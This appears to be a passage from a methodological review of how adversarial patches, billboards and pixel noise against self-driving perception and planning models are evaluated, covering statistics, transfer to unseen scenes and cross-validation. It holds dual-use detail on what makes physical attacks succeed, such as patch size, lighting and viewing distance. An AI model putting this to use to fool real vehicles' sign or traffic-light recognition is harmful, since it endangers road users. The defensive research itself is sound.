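Infractions add a second source of variation, because each one either happens or doesn't. In the 40-scenario study, changing noon to sunset reduced the car's average distance from its normal path by 23%, but reduced the penalty in traffic by 34%. On the 12 left turns without traffic, patterns of three, four and five rectangles gave average penalties of 3.83, 1.83 and 4.17. More rectangles should not make an attack weaker, so the dip at four is probably noise. The difference between four and five rectangles totals about 28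 points over all 12 scenarios, which is less than the penalty for five collisions.

Small sets of routes have the same problem. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) averages its closed-loop results over ten Bench2Drive routes, so a single route changing from a pass to a fail raises the failure rate by ten percentage points.

An attack can even seem to improve driving. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which alters the text given to driving models rather than the images, found that a deviation sometimes hid one kind of failure while causing another. A similar effect may explain why random colours brought the car closer to the road centre than no attack did during the left turn in the neural-rendering study.

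The shape of the road also affects how easily an attack works. On a straight road, a model that does nothing stays in its lane for a while. In a bend, it has to steer at the right moment, so a pattern only needs to delay or weaken that decision. Yang and colleagues likewise suggest that straight roads are hardest to attack because they are simplest to drive. The average result for a set of scenarios depends on its mix of roads. With the same patterns but 80% straight roads and 10% of each kind of turn, their average penalty would have been about 5.5 instead of 6.65.

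### What a separate fit for each scenario can show

If a search finds a harmful pattern in each of 40 scenarios, the model's weakness extends beyond one unusual street. This is useful to developers, who want to find as many failures as possible. A pattern that works in one scene is also enough for some attackers, such as one who controls a single billboard and only needs a patch that works there. Both Wong and colleagues and the vision-language studies assume this kind of attacker.

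It does not show that any of the 40 patterns would work in a 41st scenario. With e(δ, s) again standing for the effect of pattern δ in scenario s, a separate fit for each scenario measures something close to the left-hand side of

E[ max e(δ, s) ] ≥ max E[ e(δ, s) ],

where each maximum is over all patterns δ. The right-hand side is the best that one fixed pattern can do on average. The left-hand side can never be smaller, since the best pattern for a scenario does at least as well there as any other pattern. Real searches are imperfect, so a measured average is not a strict upper limit, but it is likely to flatter what a single pattern could achieve.

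The difference could be large. For each scenario, Yang and colleagues searched for one pattern that steered the car left and another that steered it right, and kept the stronger one. A single pattern for all 40 roads could not be chosen to steer left on some and right on others.

A perturbation called "universal" may have been fitted to only one driving scenario. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) use the term for a perturbation that works on most images of a single scenario. They fitted a separate perturbation to each of 14 driving videos, applied it to every frame of that video, and report steering errors above 3.5° on 96.3% of images. *Off the Rails*, by contrast, reports its patch results on one recorded drive separately from those on many.

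*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a design better suited to the question. It fitted one noise pattern to various images collected in CARLA, then added that pattern to the camera images while two models, UniAD and VAD, drove in the simulator. This measures transfer to unseen scenes if the collected images include none of the test routes.

The 40-scenario study could have run a similar test with the patterns it already had. Testing each of the 40 patterns in the other 39 scenarios gives 1,560 combinations, or 15,600 drives at ten drives each. In the 2019 study, a drive took 20 to 40 seconds and up to 16 simulators ran at once. At that speed, the whole test would take 5 to 11 hours, less than some of the original searches took for a single scenario.

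## One recorded drive compared with many

Testing on recorded drives takes less computation than testing in a simulator, because the images already exist and the planner has to plan only once per scene. *Off the Rails* takes advantage of this to test its patch attack, DERAIL, on one NAVSIM driving log and then on many. The patches raised the collision rates of four planners by 8 to 25 percentage points on the single log, and by 1 to 12 points when averaged over many logs.

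According to the study's appendix, every log had its own patch, which was tested on the scenes it was fitted to, so the difference between the two sets of results is not the effect a patch loses on unfamiliar streets. The results are still useful, mainly because they show how little can be concluded from one log.

The four planners are DiffusionDrive and three versions of a planner called GTRS (DP, Aug and Dense). Each one scores a fixed list of candidate paths and picks the highest. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates and GTRS-Dense has 16,384. Suppose a change in the image can shift any candidate's score by at most Δ. The planner can then switch from its usual path, with score ℓ₁, to another with score ℓ₂ only if

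ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ ≤ 2Δ.

Where two scores are close, a slight shift can replace a safe path with a dangerous one. Where they are far apart, the same shift changes nothing. The effect of a patch is therefore likely to vary a lot from scene to scene. (The study presents its version of this condition as sufficient for a switch, but the proof only shows that it is necessary.)

### Twelve scenes from one log

The study pastes the patch digitally onto a nearby vehicle and leaves out scenes without a suitable vehicle. For comparison, it also tests a patch with a random texture. The table gives the results on the single log, with the number of collisions they imply in brackets.

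| Planner | Collision rate, no patch | Random patch | Fitted patch | Score, no patch | Random patch | Fitted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.67% (2) | 25.00% (3) | 33.33% (4) | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GTRS-DP | 8.33% (1) | 8.33% (1) | 25.00% (3) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.67% (2) | 16.67% (2) | 25.00% (3) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.33% (1) | 8.33% (1) | 33.33% (4) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

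The counts are inferred from the rates, which are all multiples of one twelfth. The log probably supplied 12 scenes, although the study doesn't give the number. Twenty-four scenes would also fit, but only if all twelve collision counts were even. A number like 12 is plausible because the appendix estimates 3,000 to 5,000 usable scenes in 136 logs, or 22 to 37 per log, before excluding scenes without a suitable vehicle.

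The score is NAVSIM's combined measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards progress, safe distances and comfort. According to *NAVSIM*, a scene scores zero if the planner is at fault in a collision with another road user. With 12 scenes, each new collision can lower the average by up to 0.083. The fitted patch added one collision for GTRS-Aug, whose score fell by 0.08, and three for GTRS-Dense, whose score fell by 0.23. It added two each for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP, whose scores fell by 0.15 and 0.13. Nearly all of the fall in scores can come from these collisions, so the lower scores add little evidence beyond the collision counts.

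In the study's table, the random patch alone accounts for one of DiffusionDrive's two extra collisions, but according to the text, it left collision rates unchanged for all four planners. The text also gives GTRS-Dense's collision rate without a patch as 16.7%, twice the figure in the table. Each discrepancy amounts to a single collision because the counts are so small.

### How weak two extra collisions are

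Each planner met the same scenes with and without the patch, so the right comparison is a paired one. McNemar's exact test looks only at the scenes whose outcome changed. If the patch had no real effect, each of those scenes would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. When n scenes changed and all of them got worse, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

For DiffusionDrive, the best case for the attack is that the patch caused two new collisions and prevented none. That gives p = 0.5, so a patch with no real effect would produce a change this lopsided half the time. If the patch had instead prevented both original collisions and caused four new ones, p would be 0.69. The best-case p-values for the other planners are 0.5 for GTRS-DP, 1.0 for GTRS-Aug and 0.25 for GTRS-Dense. Even if it prevented no collisions, the patch would have to cause at least six new ones to bring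 p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The exact test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that with 10 to 30 pairs its false-positive rate averaged about 1% instead of the nominal 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. This lowers the best-case p-value to 0.25 for DiffusionDrive and 0.125 for GTRS-Dense. Five new collisions would then be enough for significance at the 5% level, but none of the four planners comes close to that.

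All four planners did get worse, with eight extra collisions in total. If those eight were independent, p would be about 0.008. But the planners were probably tested on the same 12 scenes, so one difficult scene could account for as many as four of the eight. The scenes may also overlap, since two that start half a second apart can end in a collision with the same car. The test assumes independent pairs, so even these p-values are too low. Estimates for correlated frames need the methods described later under cross-validation.

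None of this means that the patch did nothing. Twelve scenes are simply too few to tell.

### The same attack over many logs

The next table gives averages over many logs. Attack success is the share of logs on which the patch counted as successful.

| Planner | Collision rate, no patch | Random patch | Fitted patch | Score, no patch | Fitted patch | Attack success, random | Attack success, fitted |
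|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 44.78% | 68.66% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 55.22% | 61.19% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 47.76% | 50.75% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 41.79% | 52.24% |

This is much better evidence that the attack works on DiffusionDrive. The fitted patches raised its collision rate by 12.3 points, while the random patch raised it by only 0.9. The fitted patches also raised GTRS-Aug's rate by 6.5 points but hardly affected the other two planners.

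The planners rank differently on the single log than over many logs. On the single log, GTRS-Dense's score fell by the largest percentage (26.2%), followed by DiffusionDrive, GTRS-DP and GTRS-Aug. Over many logs, the order was DiffusionDrive (13.4%), GTRS-Aug, GTRS-Dense and GTRS-DP. The rank correlation between the two orders is zero. Based on the single log, the study suggests that GTRS-Aug resists patches because of how its developers trained it, but GTRS-Aug was the second most affected planner over many logs.

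The study calls the single log representative. For DiffusionDrive it clearly wasn't typical, since the planner collided in 17% of its scenes without any patch, compared with 1.3% on average over many logs. Collision rates without an attack in fact vary widely between the study's tests:

| Planner | Single log | Patch test, many logs | Noise test, many logs | Smaller noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
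| DiffusionDrive | 16.67% | 1.30% | 0.99% | 0.87% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.33% | 9.34% | 11.28% | 14.72% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.67% | 2.59% | 9.51% | 13.78% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.33% | 0.69% | 7.90% | 11.12% |

The patch test and the larger noise test both use the first half of NAVSIM's test logs, yet GTRS-Dense's rate differs by 7.2 points between them, more than three times the patch's effect on this planner. The patch test keeps only scenes with a vehicle nearby, which should make collisions more common, not rarer. Comparisons within one test are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between tests.

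*Off the Rails* compares DiffusionDrive's collision rates in two tests, 13.6% under patches and 38.4% under pixel noise. It attributes the difference to the fact that one patch has to work in many visual contexts. But the noise had a separate pattern for each scene and also covered the whole front-camera image, so the patch's smaller area could explain much of the difference by itself.

The many-log test is also less representative than its size suggests. The 136 logs come from 16 recording sessions, each with one vehicle on one day, so many logs may share streets and weather. The study's 3,000 to 5,000 usable scenes are fewer than half of the 12,146 that *PlanWAM* (2026) reports for NAVSIM's full test set. To make the test harder, NAVSIM's developers removed scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction, which cut that strategy's score from 79% to 22%. A collision rate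 on the remaining scenes therefore does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

### Why a random patch "succeeds" on half the logs

All eight attack success rates are multiples of 1/67, which suggests that the study counted success once per log over 67 logs. The appendix partly confirms this by describing a test on half of the 136 logs, or 68, one of which may have had no scene with a suitable vehicle. But the success rates in the larger noise test fit multiples of 1/70, and 70 is more than half of 136, so the exact number of logs is uncertain.

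Every success rate in the single-log results is either 0% or 100%, which supports the view that the study counted logs, not scenes. With the random patch, GTRS-Aug's score fell by only 0.01%, but the success rate was 100%. If the study had counted scenes, the scores on all 12 would have had to fall while the average barely changed.

The appendix defines success as any fall in the score, however small. A meaningless change to the image will slightly raise the score on some logs and lower it on others, so it should succeed about half the time. The random patches succeeded on 42% to 55% of logs, as one would expect from noise.

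For GTRS-Aug, the fitted patches succeeded on 34 logs and the random patch on 32. Fitting the patch barely raised the success rate, but it more than tripled the collision rate. Any fall in the score counts as a success, whether it is 0.01% or 50%, so the success rate captures almost none of this effect. If the score stayed the same on the other 33 logs, it must have fallen by about 15% on average on the 34 where the patch succeeded. The harm would then be concentrated in half the logs, but the study reports no results for individual logs to confirm this.

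McNemar's test can also compare the fitted and random patches log by log, although the published totals don't show which logs overlap. For GTRS-Aug and GTRS-DP, no possible overlap gives a p-value below 0.05. For GTRS-Dense, whether the p-value falls below 0.05 depends on the overlap. For DiffusionDrive, the p-value is about 0.05 with the least favourable overlap and far lower with the most favourable.

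Collision rate and score drop are more informative because they measure the size of the effect. As on the single log, new collisions can explain most of the fall in score, so the two measures are not independent evidence. DiffusionDrive's score fell by 0.12 while its collision rate rose by 0.12, and for GTRS-Aug both changed by about 0.07.

Both measures still need the random patch as a control, because any patch hides part of a vehicle and adds colours that are rare in the planner's input. The random patch measures how much harm this does without fitting. It can even seem to help, as when the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive left the road fell from 1.86% to 0.94%. A single random texture can also be unusually harmful or harmless by luck. The neural-rendering study used a stricter control, comparing its fitted colours with the best of 50 random colourings.

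### One patch per log

According to the appendix of *Off the Rails*, the study fitted one patch to all the usable scenes of a log, tested it on those same scenes, and averaged the results over the logs. It also used those scenes to choose which version of each patch to keep. The many-log table therefore seems to describe about 67 different patches for each planner, with no held-out logs or scenes. The less detailed main text suggests instead that one patch served all the logs, since it refers to a single universal patch fitted "across all scenes".

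Each patch was fitted to one log and tested on that same log, so the drop from the single-log result to the many-log result does not measure transfer to unseen scenes. The drop also does not support the study's own explanation, that varied scenes are harder to fit, because no patch had to cover more than one log. The many-log result is an average of many single-log cases, and it differs from the result for one log because logs differ.

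The design resembles that of the 40 simulated scenarios, which each had their own pattern, so this average also probably overstates how well a single patch could work across all the logs.

Even when tested on the logs they were fitted to, the patches failed to lower DiffusionDrive's score on 21 of the 67 logs and GTRS-Aug's on 33. A small average effect on new logs would therefore be evidence of poor transfer only if the average effect on the fitting logs were larger. The study reports no test of one log's patch on another log, although the patches needed for one already existed.

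### One noise pattern for every frame

Sharing one perturbation between scenes did make the attack less successful in another of the study's experiments, which used pixel noise. The study added one fixed noise pattern to every front-camera frame and compared it with noise fitted to each frame separately. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, so this test probably covered only ten logs.

| Planner | Collision rate, no attack | One shared pattern | Separate patterns | Score drop, shared | Score drop, separate |
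|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.87% | 34.74% | 44.29% | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 14.72% | 44.71% | 54.05% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.78% | 35.99% | 44.64% | 50.8% | 65.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.12% | 15.24% | 37.27% | 28.1% | 46.6% |

For three of the planners, the shared pattern caused 72% to 78% of the increase in collision rate that separate patterns caused. For GTRS-Dense, it caused only 16%. How much effectiveness a fixed pattern loses when it has to cover varied frames therefore depends heavily on the planner, much as the number of fitting images needed for photographs depended on the classifier.

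On GTRS-DP, the shared pattern lowered the score slightly more than the separate ones did. The study takes this as a sign that one direction of change works on most frames. That may be right, but separate patterns can do worse than a shared one only if their searches missed the best pattern or optimized something other than the score. There is some support for the second explanation, because the attack is designed to cause reckless motion in general. The separate patterns caused more collisions, while the shared one sent the car off the road more often (69% of scenes, compared with 52%).

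This comparison measures how hard it is to fit one pattern to many frames. The study mentions no held-out frames, so the comparison doesn't test whether the pattern works in unseen scenes.

### Billboards fitted to drive-by video

Two older studies each tested a finished perturbation on new recordings, but only of the road where they had fitted it. Both used a sign or billboard beside the road to attack models that turn camera images directly into a steering angle.

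*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) used seven clips from three public driving datasets, with 20 to 80 frames per clip and 252 in total. The researchers fitted a billboard to each clip and inserted it into that same clip. Even so, the results varied a lot between clips. For one of the four steering models, the average error ranged from 0.44° to 25.01°.

Another experiment fitted the billboard to different parts of an 80-frame clip. Fitting it to the last 40 frames produced larger errors than fitting it to the first 40. The billboard looks bigger as the car gets closer, so the later frames are easier to attack. The fits used different views of the street, but every frame came from the same approach to the same billboard.

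For the physical test, the researchers put a billboard beside a straight campus road. They recorded the approach at 10 miles per hour along three slightly different paths, fitted the billboard image to those videos, printed it, and drove past again at 20 miles per hour. They did this in three light conditions, with one billboard meant to steer the car left and another to steer it right. Unusually, they report both the average error expected from the fitting videos and the error measured in the new recording.

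| Light | Direction | Expected error | Measured error | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 38% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 77% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 63% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 32% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 50% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 56% |

On average, the measured error was about half the expected error. The paper describes it as only slightly smaller than expected in many cases, but even the best result was almost a quarter below the expected value. The road had not changed, so the loss must come from printing, the camera, the light or small differences in the drive.

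A threshold measure was misleading here too. In sunlight, the billboard meant to steer the car right had the larger average error, but with the one meant to steer it left, more frames had errors above the 19.8° limit the researchers considered dangerous (32%, compared with 19%).

*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used a similar design but made the altered sign look almost the same as the original. Its seven clips came from the same datasets and had 20 frames each, and each sign was again tested on the clip it was fitted to. The study's strength is its controls. The table gives typical steering errors for one model, Nvidia's Dave-2, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared errors.

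| Test | Fitted sign | Random noise on the sign | Original sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven recorded clips | 8.2° to 12.2° | 1.3° to 2.4° | 1.0° to 2.1° |
| New drive past the printed sign | 8.6° | 1.6° | 1.5° |

Random noise made almost no difference, so nearly all of the error came from fitting the perturbation. This is much clearer than DERAIL's result on its single log, where the random patch accounted for half of DiffusionDrive's extra collisions. Steering error is also easier to measure on a short clip than a collision rate, because every frame provides an angle rather than only a crash or no crash.

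The physical test again used one straight road, with fitting videos at 10 miles per hour and a new recording at 20. Kong and colleagues had also trained the steering model on videos of the approach to the original sign, so both the fitted sign and the model were based on footage of this road. They then imitated a closed-loop test by having a person steer a slow-moving car according to the calculated errors. With the fitted sign, the car drifted 1.5 metres from its path and reached the kerb after ten seconds. It drifted 0.47 metres with the original sign and 0.29 metres with random noise, so differences of about 20 centimetres can arise without a successful attack.

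The dataset for these physical tests has more than 20,000 frames, twice as many images as the largest sets in most of the photograph experiments. But the frames show a car approaching a sign on one stretch of road.

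## Patches measured in real and reconstructed scenes

A printed patch has to work in real light and through a real camera, but each test site requires a trip, so most physical tests cover very few places. Researchers can run more tests on real places by drawing patches onto existing street photographs, or by reconstructing a place in 3D and moving a virtual camera through it.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, chose reconstruction. They wanted to know from where a fixed patch still works once someone has stuck it to an object. Let θ describe how the camera sees the object, including distance, angle and zoom, and let S(θ) be 1 if the attack succeeds under those conditions and 0 if it fails. The patch's operational envelope is

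E = { θ : S(θ) = 1 },

the set of all conditions under which the patch works. A patch that fools a model from one spot on the road has a tiny envelope, and one that works along the whole approach has a large one.

To map the envelope, Yuan and Zhang photograph the scene without a patch from many sides and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. They fit a patch to a single view and insert it into the reconstruction. The insertion is difficult because they have a patched image from only that view, in which a sticker on a stop sign looks the same as a sheet floating in front of it. They therefore keep the patch close to the sign's surface and use unpatched images from other views to check that nothing else in the scene changes. Then they render the scene from new positions and run the model on these images.

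### Seven scenes, photographed and rendered

Yuan and Zhang tested the method on three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder, each in its own scene. They printed the patches, attached them and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from the same position. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen.

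They also tested the flat overlay, a common shortcut that reshapes the patch to fit the view and pastes it onto a picture of the unpatched scene. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22 | 31.71 | 57.66 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
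| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

The overlay was least accurate at close range and steep angles, where it predicted success in 59.85% of views but the printed patch succeeded in only 0.19%. Yuan and Zhang explain that the overlay shows the patch as if it faced the camera, even where a real sticker would be seen from the side.

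The main reported result is a consistency of 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for the overlay. Consistency is 100% minus the difference, in percentage points, between the predicted and real success rates. This measure overstates the reconstruction's accuracy because it compares averages across the eight conditions, which lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The reconstruction predicted too few successes in three conditions and too many in the other five. In individual conditions, it was off by 6.3 points on average and the overlay by 19.0, so the reconstruction is still clearly more accurate overall.

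It does worst, with a consistency of 82.53%, in the nearly head-on view from over three metres, where it predicted 1.7 times the real success rate. Beyond three metres, the flat overlay was closer to the photographs at both angles. This is a problem for driving, since a car's camera sees most signs from more than three metres away. Yuan and Zhang suspect that the target covers too few pixels at that range, and they rely mainly on near and medium distances in the rest of the study.

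Matching success rates also don't mean that the attack succeeded on the same images. If the outcomes in photographs and renderings were unrelated, they would agree on only about half of the images, yet the consistency would still be 99.30%. The study has the matched pairs needed to count agreements directly, but its table compares only the rates.

In the photographs taken at angles over 45°, the patches almost never worked from under a metre, but they worked in two thirds of views from one to three metres, more often than head-on at that distance. Geometry alone is unlikely to explain this odd pattern. Each row pools photographs of different objects, so one easy or difficult object could dominate a row. Separate results for each of the seven scenes would show how much of the variation comes from the scene and how much from the view.

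### 87 scenes with a patch for each

The larger test used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's public dataset. Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views of each scene. For attacks meant only to hide an object or suppress its correct label, they report attack gain, because a model may miss an object from a difficult angle even without a patch.

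On CO3D, patches designed to produce a chosen wrong label worked best near the view used for fitting. Success dropped sharply when the camera turned, moved around the object or changed its distance. Tilting the camera sideways mattered less, since this hardly changes the patch's size or shape in the image. Patches designed only to suppress the correct label worked over a wider range of views but also weakened with larger changes in view.

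In the driving scenes, the patches were meant to hide signs from the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The gain fell faster than on CO3D. The envelopes were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and the fitted view was not head-on. Moving the camera in one direction, but not the other, could therefore turn the sign further from view or push it towards the edge of the image. The envelopes also differed between the two detectors for the same camera movements.

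These driving results come entirely from renderings, and the study gives distances relative to the fitted view, not in metres. If that view was ten metres from the sign, halving the distance would put the camera five metres away, still in the range beyond three metres where the check against photographs was weakest. The main sweeps also varied nine conditions one at a time, but distance, angle and position in the image all change together on a real approach. The sweeps therefore cover only a small part of the possible combinations of conditions.

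Expectation over transformation, which fits a patch over simulated changes of view, greatly widened the range of views from which the patch worked. Without it, patches had almost no effect away from the fitted view. Nearly all the benefit came from simulating changes in geometry, and widening the range of simulated changes beyond a certain point did not consistently help. Larger patches worked more often but still failed outside the favourable distances and angles.

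### The same patch in another scene

All these tests kept each patch in the scene it was fitted to, so they measure transfer to new views of that scene. A patch needs some transfer of this kind to work elsewhere, because a new street also brings new distances and angles. But a patch that works on one sign from every angle could still fail on another street.

In an appendix to the study, Yuan and Zhang fitted a patch in one CO3D scene and then placed it on an object of the same type in other scenes, for example on different books. The success rate fell close to the rate at which the classifier gave the chosen label without a patch. Patches tested in the scenes they were fitted to succeeded far more often.

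This is strong evidence against expecting a patch fitted to one view of one scene to work in others. The default fitting method already simulated changes of view, but this evidently did not substitute for fitting to a variety of real scenes. However, each new scene also contained a new object, so the loss of effectiveness can't be attributed to the surroundings alone. The test covered only attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong label, which is harder than hiding an object, and it did not include the driving scenes.

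### Real signs in street photographs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) marked 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world for *REAP*, an older benchmark. For each sign, they worked out how to tilt, scale and light a patch so that it would look stuck there. They fitted one patch per class of sign to several scenes and tested it on other signs of that class. This measures whether a patch fitted to some real street scenes works in others, although a computer adds the patch to the photographs.

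The main version of REAP sorts signs into 100 classes and used five photographs to fit each patch. Patches of 10 by 10 inches raised the share of signs that three ordinary detectors missed or misread by 11 to 18 percentage points. A simpler version, REAP-S, groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size and used 50 photographs per patch. In REAP-S, patches of the same size raised that share by 23 to 32 points according to the study's table, but by 8 to 12 according to its text.

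The larger effect came with ten times as many fitting photographs, but the classes and the detectors' task also changed, so these two results don't show whether the extra photographs caused it. Testing that would require varying only the number of photographs.

Hingun and colleagues also compared REAP-S with the kind of synthetic test common in earlier work, which pastes a drawing of a sign onto photographs. The table gives attack success rates as percentages of the signs that the detector recognised without a patch.

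| Patch size | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Synthetic | 73.1 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| | Real signs | 39.2 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 inches | Synthetic | 88.3 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| | Real signs | 56.1 | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Synthetic | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| | Real signs | 82.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |

The synthetic test used 2,000 different backgrounds per class but always the same drawing of the sign. This is a much easier test than one that also varies the sign, its lighting and the angle of view. Lighting mattered most. When the researchers stopped matching each patch to the light in the photograph, the patches' success rate rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF.

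The synthetic results also did not predict which signs were vulnerable. Against YOLOF, the smallest patch succeeded on 100% of small synthetic diamonds and 71% of large ones. On real signs, the figures were 89% and 4%. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for a detector that looks for cars from above. Strips placed around the car worked best in digital tests, but a printed patch on the roof worked best outdoors.

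Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less effective against road signs than people had believed. That holds for the smaller patches, but the largest, close in size to those used on stop signs in earlier physical studies, still succeeded on more than 80% of real signs in REAP-S. They don't report success on the fitting photographs, so the generalisation gap is unknown. In a related comparison using a version of Faster R-CNN trained to resist patches, one patch per class succeeded on 5.1% of signs, and a separate patch for every sign succeeded on 16.0%.

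To check realism, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a real patch, and found that the drawn patches were close to the real ones in position and colour. This check did not test whether detectors failed on the same images, a question that Yuan and Zhang's comparison of success rates begins to address.

### Printed patches in public places

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, tested printed patches in many places three years before REAP. They fitted 60 patches using random photographs of everyday scenes. Each patch was meant to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. They gave twenty volunteers three patches each and asked them to photograph the patches in at least five public places. The volunteers took 1,011 photographs, with a median of 15 per patch. These places weren't used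 in the fitting, so the study tests transfer to unseen scenes, though not driving scenes.

Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 50% of digital tests but only 17% of photographs. Most of the drop seems to come from patch size, since the patches filled 5% to 25% of the image in the digital tests and about 2% in the photographs. Among patches covering less than a tenth of the image, the success rate was 7% in digital tests and 15% in photographs, so there is no sign that real places weakened this attack.

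Counting any reported object gives much higher rates, but these rates are weaker evidence about the effect of the fitting. Faster R-CNN reported some object on 43% of the photographed patches made for it, and on 39% of those made for another detector, SSD. The detectors often identified square patches as kites, and Braunegg and colleagues suggest that the bright colours are the reason. A plain coloured sheet might have produced similar detections, but the photographs don't include one as a control.

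### Recent tests on roads and tracks

Some recent physical tests still use a single site. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) used a slow-moving car to film a pedestrian holding a printed patch, on one road and within one time window. Keeping the site fixed makes the comparison between the patch and a blank sheet fairer, but it doesn't test whether the patch works in other scenes.

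Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, designed patches to make a detector classify a red traffic light as green. They chose the detector and fitted the patches using 388 photographs of a portable construction-site traffic light in various outdoor settings. They then tested printed patches at different outdoor locations, but judged success by eye and did not report a success rate or the number of locations.

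Next, they drove a self-driving research car past traffic lights in a closed test area. Under a bright, clear sky, the patch only slightly lowered the system's confidence, but under cloud the system sometimes read red as green. Where several lights applied to the car, patching one did not change its decision, because the system used the others. A patch that fools the detector can therefore still fail because of the junction's layout. The researchers had fitted these patches to images of three lights in the same test area, so the drives do not measure transfer to unseen junctions.

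*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested its attack with a model car on two indoor tracks with different floors, lighting and layouts. But the attack shows its patches on a screen and switches between them during the drive, so even complete success on both tracks would be weak evidence of how a single printed patch would perform.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models in the same rooftop car park. Only two of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked (6.67%). The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to unknown sign-recognition models.

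In their tests, three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second, and kept it there until they had passed it, even when it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every point of the approach where the car could otherwise recognise the sign. Gaps in a patch's operational envelope therefore matter on the road, and a patch that works in half of all views would usually fail.

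## How to design cross-validation over driving scenarios

A researcher with ten driving scenarios can fit a perturbation to eight and test it on the other two, but the result may depend heavily on which two. Cross-validation repeats the fit and test, leaving out a different pair each time, until every scenario has been used once for testing, and then averages the results.

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k equal parts, called folds. They leave out one fold, fit to the rest, test on the fold left out, and repeat this for each fold in turn. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each fold holds a single item. Statisticians developed these methods for predictive models, but in a study of perturbations, the researcher refits the perturbation each time and keeps the driving model under attack the same.

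No published driving study seems to have tested a perturbation by rotating its held-out scenarios in this way. The most useful guidance comes from statistics, ecology and research on driving models that doesn't involve attacks, and some of it needs adapting.

### Leaving out whole scenarios

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation assigns items to folds at random. With driving frames, this puts images taken half a second apart in both the fitting and test sets, so the test set mostly repeats the fitting scenes.

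Ecologists have the same problem when they track animals. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, modelled the habitat choices of 43 female elk from satellite tracking data. When they spread each animal's positions over all five folds, the model seemed to predict extremely well. When they kept all of an animal's positions in one fold, the model performed notably worse, and its performance varied much more from fold to fold. They call this grouped form block cross-validation, and across their simulations and case studies they found it almost always more appropriate for predictions about new groups.

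For a perturbation, the counterpart of an elk is at least a whole scenario. Using the earlier notation, let δ₋ᵢ be the perturbation fitted without the fold that contains scenario sᵢ. The grouped estimate of the effect on held-out scenarios is

F̂ = (1/n) × [ e(δ₋₁, s₁) + … + e(δ₋ₙ, sₙ) ].

Each scenario counts equally, however many frames it has. Testing each perturbation on the scenarios it was fitted to, as well as on the held-out ones, gives the generalisation gap without fitting any more perturbations.

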